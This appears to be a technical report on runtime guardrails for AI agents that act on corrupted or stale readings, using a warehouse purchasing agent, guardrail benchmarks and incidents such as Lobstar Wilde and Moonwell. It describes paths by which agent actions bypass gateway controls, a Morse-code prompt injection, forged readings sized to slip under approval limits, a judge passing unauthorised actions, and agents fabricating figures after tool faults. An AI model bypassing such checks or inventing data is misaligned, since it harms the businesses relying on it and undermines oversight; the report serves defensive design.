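# Runtime guardrails for AI agents that act on wrong or stale data

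## How an agent turns readings into actions, and where a guardrail checks them

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. Businesses let agents look up accounts, issue refunds, order stock and transfer money. A runtime guardrail is a check, separate from the agent's reasoning, that allows, holds or blocks an action before it takes effect.

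Much of the work on guardrails deals with attackers and with agents that overreach. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) traces the risk to unsafe user requests, attacks, and imperfect reasoning by the agent. But an agent that is not under attack, follows a sensible instruction, and reasons correctly can still do damage if it works from a figure that is wrong or out of date. For example, a wrong stock count can lead it to order the wrong quantity, and a spending limit that should have stopped the order may let it through.

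### The agent loop

In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, OpenAI engineer Michael Bolin (2026) describes the basic cycle of the company's coding agent, Codex. Agents that buy things work in much the same way. The software around the model, called the harness, assembles a prompt from the instructions, a list of available tools and the user's message. The model responds with either a final message or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "look up this part in the warehouse database". The harness runs the call, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model responds with a final message. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

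The model's only information about the current state of the world is the text in that prompt. A reading is any value that arrives this way, such as a database field, a sensor value, a price on a web page, a line in a file, or a fact the agent stored last week. Codex keeps the old prompt as an exact prefix of the new one so that repeated queries take less computation. A stock count returned by the second tool call is therefore still in the prompt, unchanged, at the fiftieth, even if the stock in the warehouse has changed since. When the conversation grows past a certain length, the harness replaces it with a condensed version, and the agent then works from a summary of its readings.

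Take a purchasing agent for a warehouse. Its instruction is to keep 500 units of a part in stock, at $25 each, and to order the shortfall. Any order above $10,000 needs a manager's approval. The agent calls the stock tool and gets back 220. It subtracts, finds a shortfall of 280, and composes a call to the ordering tool for 280 units at a total of $7,000. At this point the order is only a proposed action, a tool call that the agent has chosen and the harness has not yet run. Once the harness runs it, the supplier has an order and the company owes the money. The $7,000 is the action value, the quantity that the action commits. In general

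action value = $25 × (500 − stock reading)

and, if the price and the target stay fixed, the stock reading is the only thing in that formula that the agent has to find out.

Real ordering agents have more inputs. *Flowr* (2026), a design for supermarket chains, has an ordering agent that combines stock positions with demand forecasts, supplier lead times, minimum order quantities and past prices. Some of its readings come from other agents, including one that monitors inventory and another that forecasts demand. The ordering agent's draft goes to an agent that deals with suppliers and, at the same time, to a person for review and approval.

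### Between proposal and execution

The guardrail sits in the gap between the model's request and the harness's execution of it. Lin and colleagues write the job as a function. At each step the guardrail G receives the task instruction e, the history H of observations and actions so far, and the proposed action a, and it returns a decision:

G(e, H, a) = PASS, HOLD or BLOCK

For the purchasing agent, e is the instruction to keep 500 units, H contains the reading of 220, and a is the order for 280. PASS lets the order run and BLOCK prevents it. In *DreamGuard*, HOLD interrupts an action when the evidence of danger is weak or has built up over several steps. Here, it would suspend the order until a fresh count or a manager's approval arrived.

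Designs differ in what they pass to the guardrail and in what happens after a refusal. In *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer through its screen, the guardrail receives the instruction, the current state of the interface and the candidate action. If it refuses the action, it sends the agent a short explanation, and the agent proposes another action from the same state. In *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the guardrails receive the agent's current plan, the tool call and its arguments. They check whether the arguments fit the tool, whether the agent has skipped a tool it needed, and whether the call is redundant. They can return corrective feedback, for instance that a required parameter is missing, and after a set number of failed retries they block the call permanently and alert a person. Across 580 test scenarios, these guardrails recovered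 19.9% of the agents' failures, with a false positive rate of 0.5%.

When a person makes the final decision, the options are usually simple. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found approval prompts in 15 production systems. The simplest prompts offer only allow or deny, while some systems let the user specify in advance which actions run freely, which need a prompt and which never run. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes a case much like the warehouse example, in which a procurement agent intends to place a $45,000 order, above a $10,000 threshold. The system suspends the order and sends it to the supply chain manager, who approves it before it goes out. However, the agent itself retrieves the company's rules and reasons about whether its order complies. This check is weaker than a guardrail in the sense used here, because a fault in the agent's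 reasoning can also affect the check.

A guardrail must also be on the path the action takes. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists 15 paths by which an agent's decision can reach the outside world and eight arrangements of runtime controls. A gateway between the harness and its tool servers receives the full content of each request that passes through it, so it could check an order's quantity and price. But if the agent writes a short script that connects directly to the supplier, the order bypasses the gateway. A control in the operating system's kernel records nearly everything the agent's processes do, but not the content of messages, so it would log a connection to the supplier without the $7,000. According to the paper's analysis, five of the 15 paths escape every arrangement that doesn't reach the kernel, including jobs the agent hands to a scheduler and background processes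 that outlive the original call. The test workload used four of the 15 paths, and the results for the other 11 rest on the analysis alone.

### Rules, classifiers and judges

Most guardrails are one of three kinds. The first kind, written rules, checks the agent's call, and sometimes other facts, against conditions that people have coded. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) wrote such rules in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and tested them on a benchmark of customer-service tasks. Agents carried out at least 33 calls that the rules forbid without the guardrail, and none with it. Written rules always give the same verdict for the same call and facts, but anything they don't cover goes unchecked.

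Trained classifiers learn from labelled examples and return a category or a risk score. Early ones, such as Llama Guard, classify text. *AgentTrust* (2026) points out that their verdict on a command that wipes a disk depends on the surrounding words, even though what matters is that the command can't be undone. *DreamGuard* classifies sequences of agent actions and takes about 25 milliseconds per call. On the benchmark that supplied its training data, it flagged 96.3% of dangerous runs and 3.7% of safe ones. On AgentDojo, a benchmark it had not trained on, it flagged 76.9% of dangerous runs and 29.4% of safe ones, so a company that installs such a classifier should expect to recalibrate it on its own traffic.

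The third kind of guardrail is a general-purpose language model acting as a judge, with the policy in its prompt. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one that replaces human approval in the company's coding agent. A fast first pass gives a yes or no, and a slower pass with written reasoning re-examines whatever the first one flags. The judge blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's staff. It also let through 17% (about nine) of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, though this rate is a rough estimate because the sample is small. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Judges can take account of a user's wishes, which numerical rules can't, but they add delay. GuardAgent, a guardrail of this kind that Lin and colleagues ran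 for comparison, took roughly five to seven seconds per call.

### Authority limits and budgets

The most common written rule for actions that commit money is an authority limit, which is the largest action value an agent may commit without further approval. An action's margin is the difference between its value and the limit that applies to it. The purchasing agent's limit is $10,000, so its $7,000 order leaves a margin of $3,000.

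Amazon's cloud division offers such limits as a product. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives the example of a refund tool that only a user named John may use, for refunds of "$500 or less". The rule permits a call if the caller's login carries the name John and the amount in the call is below 500. The system denies any call that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids a call overrides one that permits it. The description allows a refund of exactly $500 but the rule does not, a mismatch that a reviewer could easily miss. The amount comes from the call's arguments, so it is whatever number the agent put there.

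An authority limit on single actions does not cap their total. Two orders of $7,000 each pass a $10,000 limit but together commit $14,000. A budget prevents this by capping the total that actions may commit over a period. AWS's *Create a payment session* shows a budget of $100 that lasts 60 minutes, and the service denies further payments once the money or time runs out. AP2 is an open standard for purchases by agents, and its *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* defines an "Amount Range" for a payment and a separate "Budget" for the total over repeated payments. These constraints matter most when the buyer has signed the conditions beforehand and is away at the time of purchase, as with an instruction to spend no more than $1,000 on two concert tickets when they go on sale.

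A guardrail can enforce an authority limit, such as the $10,000 rule, using only the amount in the call. To enforce a budget, it also needs a record of earlier payments, so AP2 requires whoever verifies repeated payments to keep track of the previous ones. In an example from Sankar and colleagues, an account has spent 60 units of a budget of 100, so a request to spend 70 more fails, while a request for 40 would fit. But the 60 is also a reading, and if the record is missing one recent payment, the rule will approve 40 units that the account no longer has.

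### The guardrail's own readings

Sankar and colleagues prove that, under their system, an agent cannot cause a change that the rules deny, provided that every consequential call passes through the guardrail and the facts given to the guardrail match the real state of affairs. The first condition is the problem that Toyoda and colleagues measure. The second is harder to verify from inside the system. *LEANGUARD* denies a call whenever a value it needs is missing or malformed. This is a sound precaution, but it does not catch a well-formed value that is wrong, such as a stock count of 220 when the shelf holds a different number.

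Guardrails differ a good deal in how much of the evidence reaches them. The table follows the purchasing agent's stock count into six designs.

| Guardrail | What it receives | Where the count of 220 would appear |
|---|---|---|
| Refund rule from AWS | Arguments of the call, identity of the caller | Nowhere; only the amount computed from it |
| Judge from Anthropic | User's messages and the agent's tool calls | Nowhere, unless the user or a later call repeats it |
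| Checks by Naik and colleagues | Plan, call and arguments | In the plan, if the agent wrote it there |
| *OSGuard* | Instruction, interface state, candidate action | On the screen, if the stock page is open |
| Classifier by Lin and colleagues | Instruction, history, proposed action | In the history, as the agent received it |
| Rules by Sankar and colleagues | Call, fresh snapshot of the backend, past events | In the snapshot, if a rule uses it |

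Anthropic withholds tool outputs from its judge because hostile instructions usually enter through them. The company acknowledges that, as a result, if the agent cancels a job the user never named, the judge cannot tell whether the job's identifier came from a query or was made up. Passing the outputs to the judge would not guarantee a correct decision, because a guardrail that receives the same false information as the agent has no better grounds for deciding. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes evidence that influences a decision from evidence that supports it, and observes that a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action without supporting it.

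Suppose the stock count of 220 is wrong because a sensor failed, the count is a week old, or it belongs to another warehouse. The agent still subtracts correctly. The order for 280 units is well formed, and its $7,000 cost is under the $10,000 limit, so the rule allows it. Having the guardrail take its own snapshot of the stock database doesn't help if the wrong count came from that database. Every guardrail, even the simplest spending rule, works from readings or from numbers an agent derived from them, so its verdict can be wrong when the readings are wrong.

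## What counts as a corrupted reading

A reading is corrupted when it does not match the fact the agent uses it to represent, whether it is a value from a failed sensor, a week-old count or a count from another warehouse.

For a number, that fact has four parts: the thing it concerns, the quantity, the unit and the time. The purchasing agent uses 220 as the number of single units of one part that its own warehouse holds at the moment of ordering. If r is the reading and x is the true value of that fact, the reading is corrupted when

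|r − x| > ε

where ε is the largest error the company can tolerate for the action that follows. At $25 a unit, a miscount of two units changes the order by $50, which probably matters to nobody. If the reading is a name, a status or an address, there is no distance to measure, and the question is whether it has the right meaning for the task.

Whether a value is corrupted depends on its use. Last Monday's count is fine for a report on that day but wrong for today's order. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) use a similar test in *RITE*, a benchmark built from e-commerce workflows. They define a silent error as a tool result that looks plausible, fits the expected format and carries no sign of failure, but differs from the correct one in "task-relevant meaning". In their example, a profile tool labels a viewer of football videos "local sports" until an update makes it give too much weight to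 one video's mention of blockchain tokens. It then returns "blockchain", a valid label that will lead to wrong recommendations.

### Six kinds

The examples below all concern a shelf that really holds 480 units, so the correct order would be for 20.

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong value | A faulty shelf sensor returns 220 |
| Stale value | The count was 220 on Monday, and a delivery arrived on Tuesday |
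| Wrong unit or scale | The tool returns 48, counting boxes of ten, and the agent takes them for single units |
| Right value of the wrong entity | The tool returns 220, the stock of the same part in another warehouse |
| Missing value | The stock field comes back empty, and the agent treats it as zero |
| Forged value | A supplier who wants a larger order changes the record to 220 |

Forgery differs from the other kinds of corruption because it is defined by its cause rather than by what is wrong with the value. A forger can produce any of the other kinds, for instance by replaying an old record that was once true.

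Different kinds of error need different repairs. A fresh query corrects a stale count but not a count from the wrong warehouse. Zhang and colleagues sort errors by what has changed. In a near-duplicate error, the tool returns a different but similar entity. In attribute drift, the entity is right but one of its attributes is wrong. A stale number was correct earlier, whereas a numeric shift moves a number to a neighbouring range, where it was never correct.

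They left stale values out of their tests, reasoning that an agent cannot recognise one without a date or an earlier value to compare. Some stale readings do carry a date. In *AgentCheck*, a tool for testing agents against faults, Mazumder and Lia (2026) had an agent ask for India's current population and replaced the 2024 figure of about 1.43 billion with the 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion. The response included a field with the year, so the agent could have seen that the figure was out of date.

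Wrong-entity errors range from obvious to nearly invisible. *When Tools Fail* (2026), a benchmark that corrupts tool outputs, includes a request for the weather in Beijing that returns the weather in Tokyo. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) describes a subtler case. An agent asks a catalogue how many samples meet two conditions, but the documentation has the name of one filter slightly wrong. The catalogue's API, the interface through which other programs query it, ignores that filter and returns an accurate count of all samples that meet the other condition, whether or not they meet both.

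Missing values are easy to overlook because the agent receives no false data and errs only when it fills the gap. To pass Mazumder and Lia's tests, an agent must treat an empty result as missing information, not as an answer of "none". A purchasing agent that reads an empty stock field as zero will order all 500 units.

### Loud and quiet faults

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, distinguishes loud faults, which come with an error message, from quiet ones, in which the call succeeds but returns a well-formed value that is wrong. He injected three loud faults into agents' tool calls: a timeout, a tool that had disappeared, and a parameter that the tool no longer recognised. His quiet fault kept the type and shape of the real result but changed the content, for example by moving a number by 20 to 60 percent, dropping an item from a list or replacing a field.

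Quiet faults also occur outside experiments that inject them. Dip and colleagues sent requests containing plausible mistakes to 15 public research APIs, and 11 answered at least one as if nothing were wrong. Ten ignored a misnamed filter and returned the unfiltered count, which in the worst case was 691 times too large. The researchers could test whether 14 of the APIs returned as many records as requested, and six returned fewer without an error. Three dropped a filter when its value contained a typo, such as an impossible date. A small mistake in a request can therefore produce a quiet fault even when the service is working as built, though how often this happens in daily use is unknown from these figures because the researchers made the mistakes on purpose.

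Researchers disagree about how to classify values that are visibly absurd but arrive without an error message. Zhang and colleagues class malformed, impossible or plainly out-of-range values as explicit failures. *When Tools Fail* treats them as corrupted output that an agent ought to catch by common sense, with examples such as a price of −$50, a count of −5 items, or a stated total of ten above a list of two. In this report they are quiet faults because they come with no error message, though they are the easiest quiet faults to catch. A rule that rejects negative counts will stop a reading of −5 but not an incorrect reading of 220.

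### Prompt injection, hallucination and bad judgement

Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads, so that the model treats them as commands. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes one such attack that did not depend on false figures. The attacker had the chatbot Grok decode a Morse code message containing a transfer instruction. Grok passed the instruction to a bot with access to a crypto wallet, and the bot sent the attacker tokens worth about $150,000.

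A forged reading contains a false fact but, unlike a prompt injection, need not contain an instruction. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent security, traces the two attacks to different weaknesses. Prompt injection exploits the model's failure to separate instructions from data, while false evidence exploits its failure to verify what it observes. A filter that strips instructions out of web pages could stop "order 5,000 units now" but would leave "480 in stock" in place, whether or not it was true. Some attacks combine the two. For example, a notice that an upload address "is deprecated, please use" another one makes a false claim and gives an instruction based on it.

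A hallucination, in the sense relevant here, occurs when the model misreports its source, as when the tool returns 480 and the agent writes 220. A corrupted reading can also lead to a hallucination. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, describe a query for an account balance that returns a status of "ok" and a garbled string in place of the amount. If the model then replies that the balance is $4,182.30, it has made the number up, but the fault in the reading prompted it to do so. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) found this most often, in up to 38% of runs, when a fault left the agent with partial data. When access was denied outright, agents tended to report the failure honestly.

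Bad judgement is a wrong decision based on accurate readings. For example, the agent reads 480 correctly but orders 280, or orders the right number from a supplier it has been told to avoid. You can often tell from a log of the run which error occurred. If the tool's output differs from the true value, the reading was corrupted. If the output was right but the agent's later text gives another number, the agent hallucinated. If both were right and the order was still wrong, the agent judged badly. Errors are harder to classify when the agent reads a true value but misunderstands what it means.

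### Evidence-grounding defects

A corrupted reading is a condition of the data, and does not by itself show that the agent did anything careless. Sheng, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *When Agents Overtrust Environmental Evidence*, offer a term for the agent's part, the evidence-grounding defect. An agent has this defect when it treats a claim it has observed as "sufficient ground for action", does not check the claim against current evidence that it could have reached, and ends up doing something wrong for the task as things really stand. They write it as

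Defect(τ, õ, q, E*) = 1

where τ is the record of the run, õ the misleading observation, q the task and E* the true state of the world. The defect is present if the run contains a wrong action and the agent based it on the claim in õ.

Each test case in the EnvTrustBench benchmark has a correct path, a false path and a way to tell them apart. In one case, the agent has to choose a ledger for a billing job. The job request, the registry of ledgers and the company's policy all point to the current ledger, but the agent also finds guidance that billing is still tied to an archived one. It fails if it writes down the archived ledger. Agents took the false path in 83.3% of 3,850 runs, under conditions the researchers designed as a stress test.

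The definition also requires that the agent could have checked the reading. If a sensor fails and no other count exists, the purchasing agent has a corrupted reading but no evidence-grounding defect. The same is true if it receives a bad count, compares it with yesterday's deliveries and rejects it. This distinction is useful for guardrails, because a rule that forces a check before action only helps when there is something to check against. However, the definition also depends on the outcome, so an agent that trusts an old note without checking and happens to be right has no defect, even though it was just as careless as one that turned out to be wrong.

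EnvTrustBench also includes claims about permission. In one case the agent reads that a database migration has passed its checks and may go ahead, when the approval records show it may not. For the purchasing agent, the equivalent would be a note saying that the manager has already approved an order. A false note would remove the limit, whatever the stock count.

### Lobstar Wilde

A loss in February 2026 shows how hard it can be to say which reading was at fault. Lobstar Wilde was an agent with a social media account and a crypto wallet that held $50,000. Its developer, Nik Pash, described the loss in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, written under the name pashpashpash. Strangers had created a token in the agent's name and given the agent five percent of the supply, about 52 million tokens. When people online begged it for money, the agent had a habit of buying a few hundred dollars'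 worth of the token, sending it to them and posting a remark about it.

Then a tool call with an overlong name made the agent's session impossible to load, so Pash had to start a new one. The agent's files survived, including those describing its personality and tools, but the conversation did not. OpenClaw, the software it ran on, normally prompts an agent to save important facts before it condenses a long conversation. A crash doesn't trigger that step, and the agent had never recorded that it held 52 million tokens. It read the old transcripts and recovered its habit of giving tokens away, but not its knowledge of what its wallet held.

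A stranger asked the agent for about $320 to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent bought roughly $300 of tokens, then checked its balance, mistook all 52 million tokens there for the ones it had just bought, and sent them all. Pash put their value at about $450,000. Early press accounts attributed the transfer to a decimal error, and the AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* attributes it to a misinterpreted request. Pash's account is one man's reconstruction, but he had access to the agent's files and transcripts, and his account explains why the agent sent exactly what the wallet held.

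The sum the agent needed was

tokens bought = balance after − balance before

At the price implied by Pash's valuation, $300 would buy about 35,000 tokens. The balance after the purchase was correct, current, in the right unit, and from the right wallet. As a measure of the purchase, though, it was about 1,500 times too large, so under a strict reading of the definition it was corrupted. But this diagnosis suggests the wrong repair, because a guardrail that queried the wallet again would have received the same 52 million and confirmed the agent's figure.

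The better candidate for the corrupted reading is the balance before the purchase, which was missing and which the agent in effect took to be zero. If the agent had still had that balance, the same 52 million would have led to the right answer. The fault also became harder to notice after the crash. Pash saw the crash's error message, but nothing in the new session indicated what was missing.

The agent's judgement was poor as well. It had just spent about $300 and could have asked how that had bought $450,000 of tokens. The case also fits Sheng and colleagues' definition, because the purchase record would have shown how many tokens the agent had bought. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* points out that a cap on the payment can work without establishing what the agent intended, so such a loss can be limited without deciding what caused it.

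### Moonwell

The wrong-unit error has an equally expensive example, this time in ordinary financial software. Moonwell is a lending protocol, a set of programs on a blockchain that make loans against collateral. On February 15, 2026 it began to misprice cbETH, a token that represents a holding of the cryptocurrency ether (ETH). According to Moonwell's own statement, reported in Catenaa's *Moonwell Oracle Error Triggers $1.8M Bad Debt* (2026), the price should have come from a multiplication:

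cbETH in dollars = cbETH in ETH × ETH in dollars

A configuration mistake made a protocol leave out the conversion from ETH to dollars when it priced cbETH. One cbETH was worth about 1.12 ETH, so the protocol priced it at $1.12 instead of roughly $2,200.

When collateral is no longer worth enough to cover a loan, lending protocols like Moonwell let outsiders repay part of the debt and take collateral in return. The false price let bots repay small debts and seize large amounts of cbETH. This left Moonwell with about $1.78 million in bad debt, or loans without enough collateral to cover them.

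As in the Lobstar case, the number itself was correct. The exchange rate really was 1.12, but it was treated as a price in dollars. The two cases differ in where the error occurred. Lobstar Wilde received a correctly labelled balance and misunderstood it, whereas Moonwell's lending programs received a reading that an earlier step had already corrupted by turning the exchange rate into a dollar price. The error was also easy to miss because $1.12 is a well-formed price. Comparing it with the market price of ETH would have exposed the error immediately, whereas in the Lobstar case the agent had never looked up the figure that needed checking.

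### Faults and forgeries

It makes sense to define a corrupted reading as one that doesn't match the facts, whether or not anyone intended the error. A fault and a forgery can give an agent the same wrong number and result in the same order, and neither the agent nor a guardrail can usually tell them apart when the reading is used.

Intention matters more when a company estimates how well a guardrail will work. The size of an accidental fault doesn't depend on the guardrail's limit, but a forger can choose a reading that keeps the order within it. If a broken sensor returns 0, the purchasing agent proposes an order for $12,500, which the manager sees because it exceeds the $10,000 limit. A forger who knows the limit can report 100 units instead, so the order comes to exactly $10,000 and goes through without approval. A check that catches nine out of ten random faults in testing could therefore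 miss every false reading from someone who knows how it works.

Experiments show that attackers gain an advantage by choosing the error. In *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted fake papers in a network of academic citations. Agents followed convincing fakes in 55.4% of runs and crude ones in 26.4%. Those agents used models from 2024, but five later models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, followed fake papers in 72.7% of runs on average. *Where Reliability Lives* (2026) tested one false claim, about a production lot that had never existed, built in exactly the form that its simulated agents' action selection accepted. Agents set to trust the source all believed the claim and acted on it between 837 and 961 times per run, while agents set to distrust the source rejected it every time.

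Faults can also be systematic. Random error averages out over repeated measurements, but an API that ignores a filter will do so on each call, so asking again returns the same wrong count. An accidental fault also soon does harm if other people can profit from it. *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration*, from Web3 Is Going Just Great, reports that both bots and people rushed to take advantage of a false price in February 2026. They could profit without forging anything, as long as they noticed the error before Moonwell corrected it. It was Moonwell's second such loss in four months, after a mispriced asset left it with almost $3.7 million in bad debt in November 2025.

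## How a wrong reading carries an action across a limit

The effect of a corrupted reading depends on the calculation that turns it into an action and on how far that action is from the limit. A large error can be harmless because the rule blocks the resulting order, while a moderate error can produce an order that the rule allows.

### From the reading to the order

Write the action value as a = f(x), where x is the true value of the fact the agent needs. If the reading is off by e, the agent computes f(x + e) instead. For a small error, the action value shifts by about

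f(x + e) − f(x) ≈ f′(x) × e

Here f′(x) is the slope of f, the change in the action value for each unit of change in the reading. The error carries the action over an authority limit L when the shift exceeds the margin, L − f(x).

For the purchasing agent, f(x) = $25 × (500 − x). The slope is −$25, so each unit missing from the count adds $25 to the order. The formula is exact here because f is linear. Suppose the shelf actually holds 220 units, so the correct order is $7,000, with a margin of $3,000.

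If the last digit goes missing and the agent reads 22, it proposes 478 units for $11,950, and the rule sends the order to the manager. If the agent reads 120, it proposes 380 units for $9,500, and the order passes although it is $2,500 too large. The $3,000 margin equals 120 units at $25 each, so the rule catches an undercount only if it exceeds 120 units.

The limit caps the damage, because an order that passes can exceed the correct amount by at most the margin. But the margin is widest when the correct order is small. If the shelf holds 480 units, the correct order is $500 and the margin is $9,500. An undercount of up to 380 units then passes, and the order can be 20 times the correct size. The limit therefore protects small routine orders the least, relative to their size.

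An overcount never triggers the limit, because it makes the order smaller. If the agent reads 420 when the shelf holds 220, it orders 80 units and leaves the warehouse 200 short. If it reads 500 or more, it proposes no order, so the guardrail has nothing to check. In either case, the company discovers the error when it runs out of the part.

### Several readings, and curves

Most orders depend on more than one reading. If the agent also looks up the price p, the action value is p × (500 − x). With 220 units on the shelf, a $1 price error changes the action value by $280.

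When the errors are random and independent, they partly cancel. The standard method for combining them is the law of propagation of uncertainty, described in JCGM's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023). JCGM is a joint committee of international measurement and standards bodies. Its method replaces the calculation with a straight-line approximation and adds the squares of the separate effects:

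u(order)² = (25 × u(stock))² + (280 × u(price))²

Each u is the standard deviation of an error, a measure of its typical size. If the stock count has a standard deviation of 40 units and the price has one of $4, their effects on the order's cost are $1,000 and $1,120, and the cost's standard deviation is about $1,500. If a single fault causes both errors and they push the cost in the same direction, the effects add up to $2,120. JCGM warns that ignoring such dependencies without good reason can lead to wrong decisions about whether something meets its specification.

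The straight-line approximation fails when the calculation curves sharply or jumps. Suppose an agent told to spend $7,000 on parts divides that amount by the price. At $25, it orders 280 units. If it misreads the price as $2.50, the approximation predicts an order of about 530 units, but the agent orders 2,800. Jumps come from ordinary purchasing rules, such as a supplier selling only pallets of 100. With 200 units on the shelf, the agent needs 300 more and buys three pallets. If it misreads the stock as 199, it calculates that it needs 301 and buys four, so a one-unit error adds $2,500 to the order.

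For such cases, JCGM recommends a Monte Carlo method, which involves drawing many possible inputs, running the calculation on each, and looking at the spread of the results. The same idea could work on an agent whose calculation isn't written down. A developer could rerun the agent on the same task with slightly different readings and record how the proposed action changes, though each rerun takes as much computation as the original run.

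### Errors in what the guardrail measures

A rule can also check a false cost for a correct order, the reverse of the stock example. Suppose the shelf holds 20 units, so the agent correctly proposes buying 480. At $25 each they cost $12,000, so the purchase needs a manager's approval. If the price tool returns $2.50, the call lists the cost as $1,200 and passes the rule. If the supplier then bills its real price, the company has committed $12,000 without approval.

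The error doesn't have to be tenfold, because a price reading of $20.83, only 17% too low, is enough to bring 480 units under the limit. A larger error is also no easier to catch. Unlike a severe undercount of stock, which produces a suspiciously large order, a severe underestimate of the price makes the total look reassuringly small.

The limit may itself depend on readings. Let v be the amount an action really commits and L the limit that really applies, and let e_v and e_L be the errors in the guardrail's figures for them. The action passes when

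v + e_v ≤ L + e_L

so understating the cost by $2,000 has the same effect as overstating the limit by $2,000.

A budget is the clearest case, because a payment missing from the ledger makes the remaining budget look larger than it is. Suppose an agent has a monthly budget of $40,000 and $36,000 is already committed, but the ledger lacks an order for $7,000. The guardrail computes $11,000 remaining instead of $4,000 and approves another $7,000 order, which takes the month's total to $43,000. If the missing entry never appears, the total overspend can reach $7,000, and if the ledger stops recording altogether, the budget no longer limits total spending.

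Other readings determine which rule applies. Banks, for example, commonly have to identify anyone who owns 25% or more of a corporate customer. In the bank compliance benchmark from *Governance at the Boundary* (Li and Wang, 2026), lowering a holding company's stake from 26% to 24% reverses the correct action. An agent that misreads 26% as 24% skips a required check, while the same two-point error at 40% would change nothing. The slope formula doesn't help here because the slope is zero on both sides of the threshold. The relevant quantity is the distance from the reading to the threshold.

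The purchasing agent could face a similar limit. Suppose the company allows orders of up to $10,000 from approved suppliers but only $1,000 from unapproved ones. If a supplier has lost its approval but the database still lists it as approved, a $7,000 order appears to be $3,000 under the limit when it is actually $6,000 over, even though every number in the order is correct.

### Guard bands

A company rarely knows the error in a particular reading, but it may know how large such errors usually are. Suppose the agent estimates the final cost of each order, including freight, and past invoices show that its errors have a standard deviation of $1,500. If the errors are normally distributed around zero, the agent will estimate an order that truly costs $7,000 at more than the $10,000 approval limit about 2.3% of the time, because the limit is two standard deviations away. It will estimate an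 order that truly costs $12,000 at $10,000 or less about 9% of the time, and the order will go through without approval.

Measurement engineers deal with the same problem when they test products against a specification. The standard treatment is a guide known as JCGM 106, which the International Organization of Legal Metrology republished as OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012). When a measured value lies very close to the limit, the chance of a wrong decision can be as high as 50%. The guide's remedy is to move the acceptance line inside the limit. The gap between the two is called a guard band:

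acceptance line = limit − z × u

Here u is the standard deviation of the error, and z depends on how much risk the company accepts. For an order that truly costs $10,000 to pass at most 5% of the time, z must be about 1.645. The guard band is then about $2,470 wide, and the acceptance line falls to about $7,530. The table shows how often the rule would hold an order under each line.

| True cost | Held with the line at $10,000 | Held with the line at $7,530 |
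|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | under 0.1% | 4.6% |
| $7,000 | 2.3% | 36% |
| $9,000 | 25% | 84% |
| $10,000 | 50% | 95% |
| $12,000 | 91% | 99.9% |

The guard band nearly eliminates unapproved $12,000 orders, but it also holds more than a third of $7,000 orders, which are well within the agent's authority, and each hold takes someone's time. A stricter band of two standard deviations, common in industry, would put the cutoff at $7,000 and hold half of the orders that truly cost that much. OIML states that, in general, reducing one kind of wrong decision increases the other for a given process and measuring system.

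The 5% applies to an order that truly costs $10,000. The share of passed orders that are over the limit can differ from 5%, because it also depends on how often the agent proposes orders near the limit. OIML illustrates the difference with a factory that makes resistors. Of every 100, 90 meet the specification and 10 do not. The factory tests them with a meter and a narrow guard band of half the meter's standard deviation. On average it accepts 83 good resistors and one bad one, so about 99% of what it ships is good. It also rejects seven good resistors, which make up 44% of everything it rejects.

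The $7,530 line would hold only about one in 800 orders of $3,000, so it would rarely interrupt an agent that mostly places orders below that amount. For an agent whose usual order is $7,000, the same line would hold orders too often, and the company would do better to get more accurate cost estimates. Halving the standard deviation to $750 would raise the line to about $8,770 and hold only about 1% of $7,000 orders.

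A guard band can also go on the other side of the limit, when acting on weak evidence is the worse mistake. In OIML's example, police measure speed with a radar that has a standard deviation of 2%. To be 99.9% sure that a driver has exceeded 100 km/h, they should issue a ticket only if the radar reads about 107 km/h or more. Similarly, if an agent freezes customers' accounts when a fraud score exceeds some limit, a company that worries more about freezing honest customers than about missing fraud would want the agent to act only on scores well above that limit.

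All these percentages assume the company knows the standard deviation of the error. If it has risen to $3,000 without anyone noticing, the $7,530 line lets through about 21% of $10,000 orders instead of 5%. OIML also assumes that people have already corrected any systematic error they have recognised, such as a meter that always reads low.

Corrupted readings often break the assumption of normal errors as well. When the $2.50 price makes a $12,000 order look like $1,200, the estimate is 7.2 standard deviations too low. A normal distribution puts the probability of such an error below one in a trillion, but misplaced decimal points are far more common than that. To catch this one with a guard band, the company would have to set the line below $1,200, which would leave the agent able to buy almost nothing. Guard bands can handle the ordinary scatter of estimates, but they do little against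 a silent fault that can return any well-formed number.

### Worst-case bounds from control theory

Robotics has a version of the guard band that relies on a maximum error instead of a probability. A control barrier function is a quantity h that measures how far a machine is from danger, with h ≥ 0 meaning safe. A filter checks each command and allows h to fall quickly when it is large but only slowly when it is close to zero. If a command would break this rule, the filter substitutes the nearest command that obeys it. A similar guardrail for the purchasing agent would cut an order to the largest safe size.

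The ordinary filter assumes that the machine knows its own position exactly. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, dropped that assumption. If the error in the estimated position is at most b, their filter accepts a command u only when

predicted change in h − b × (k₁ + k₂ × |u|) ≥ −α(h)
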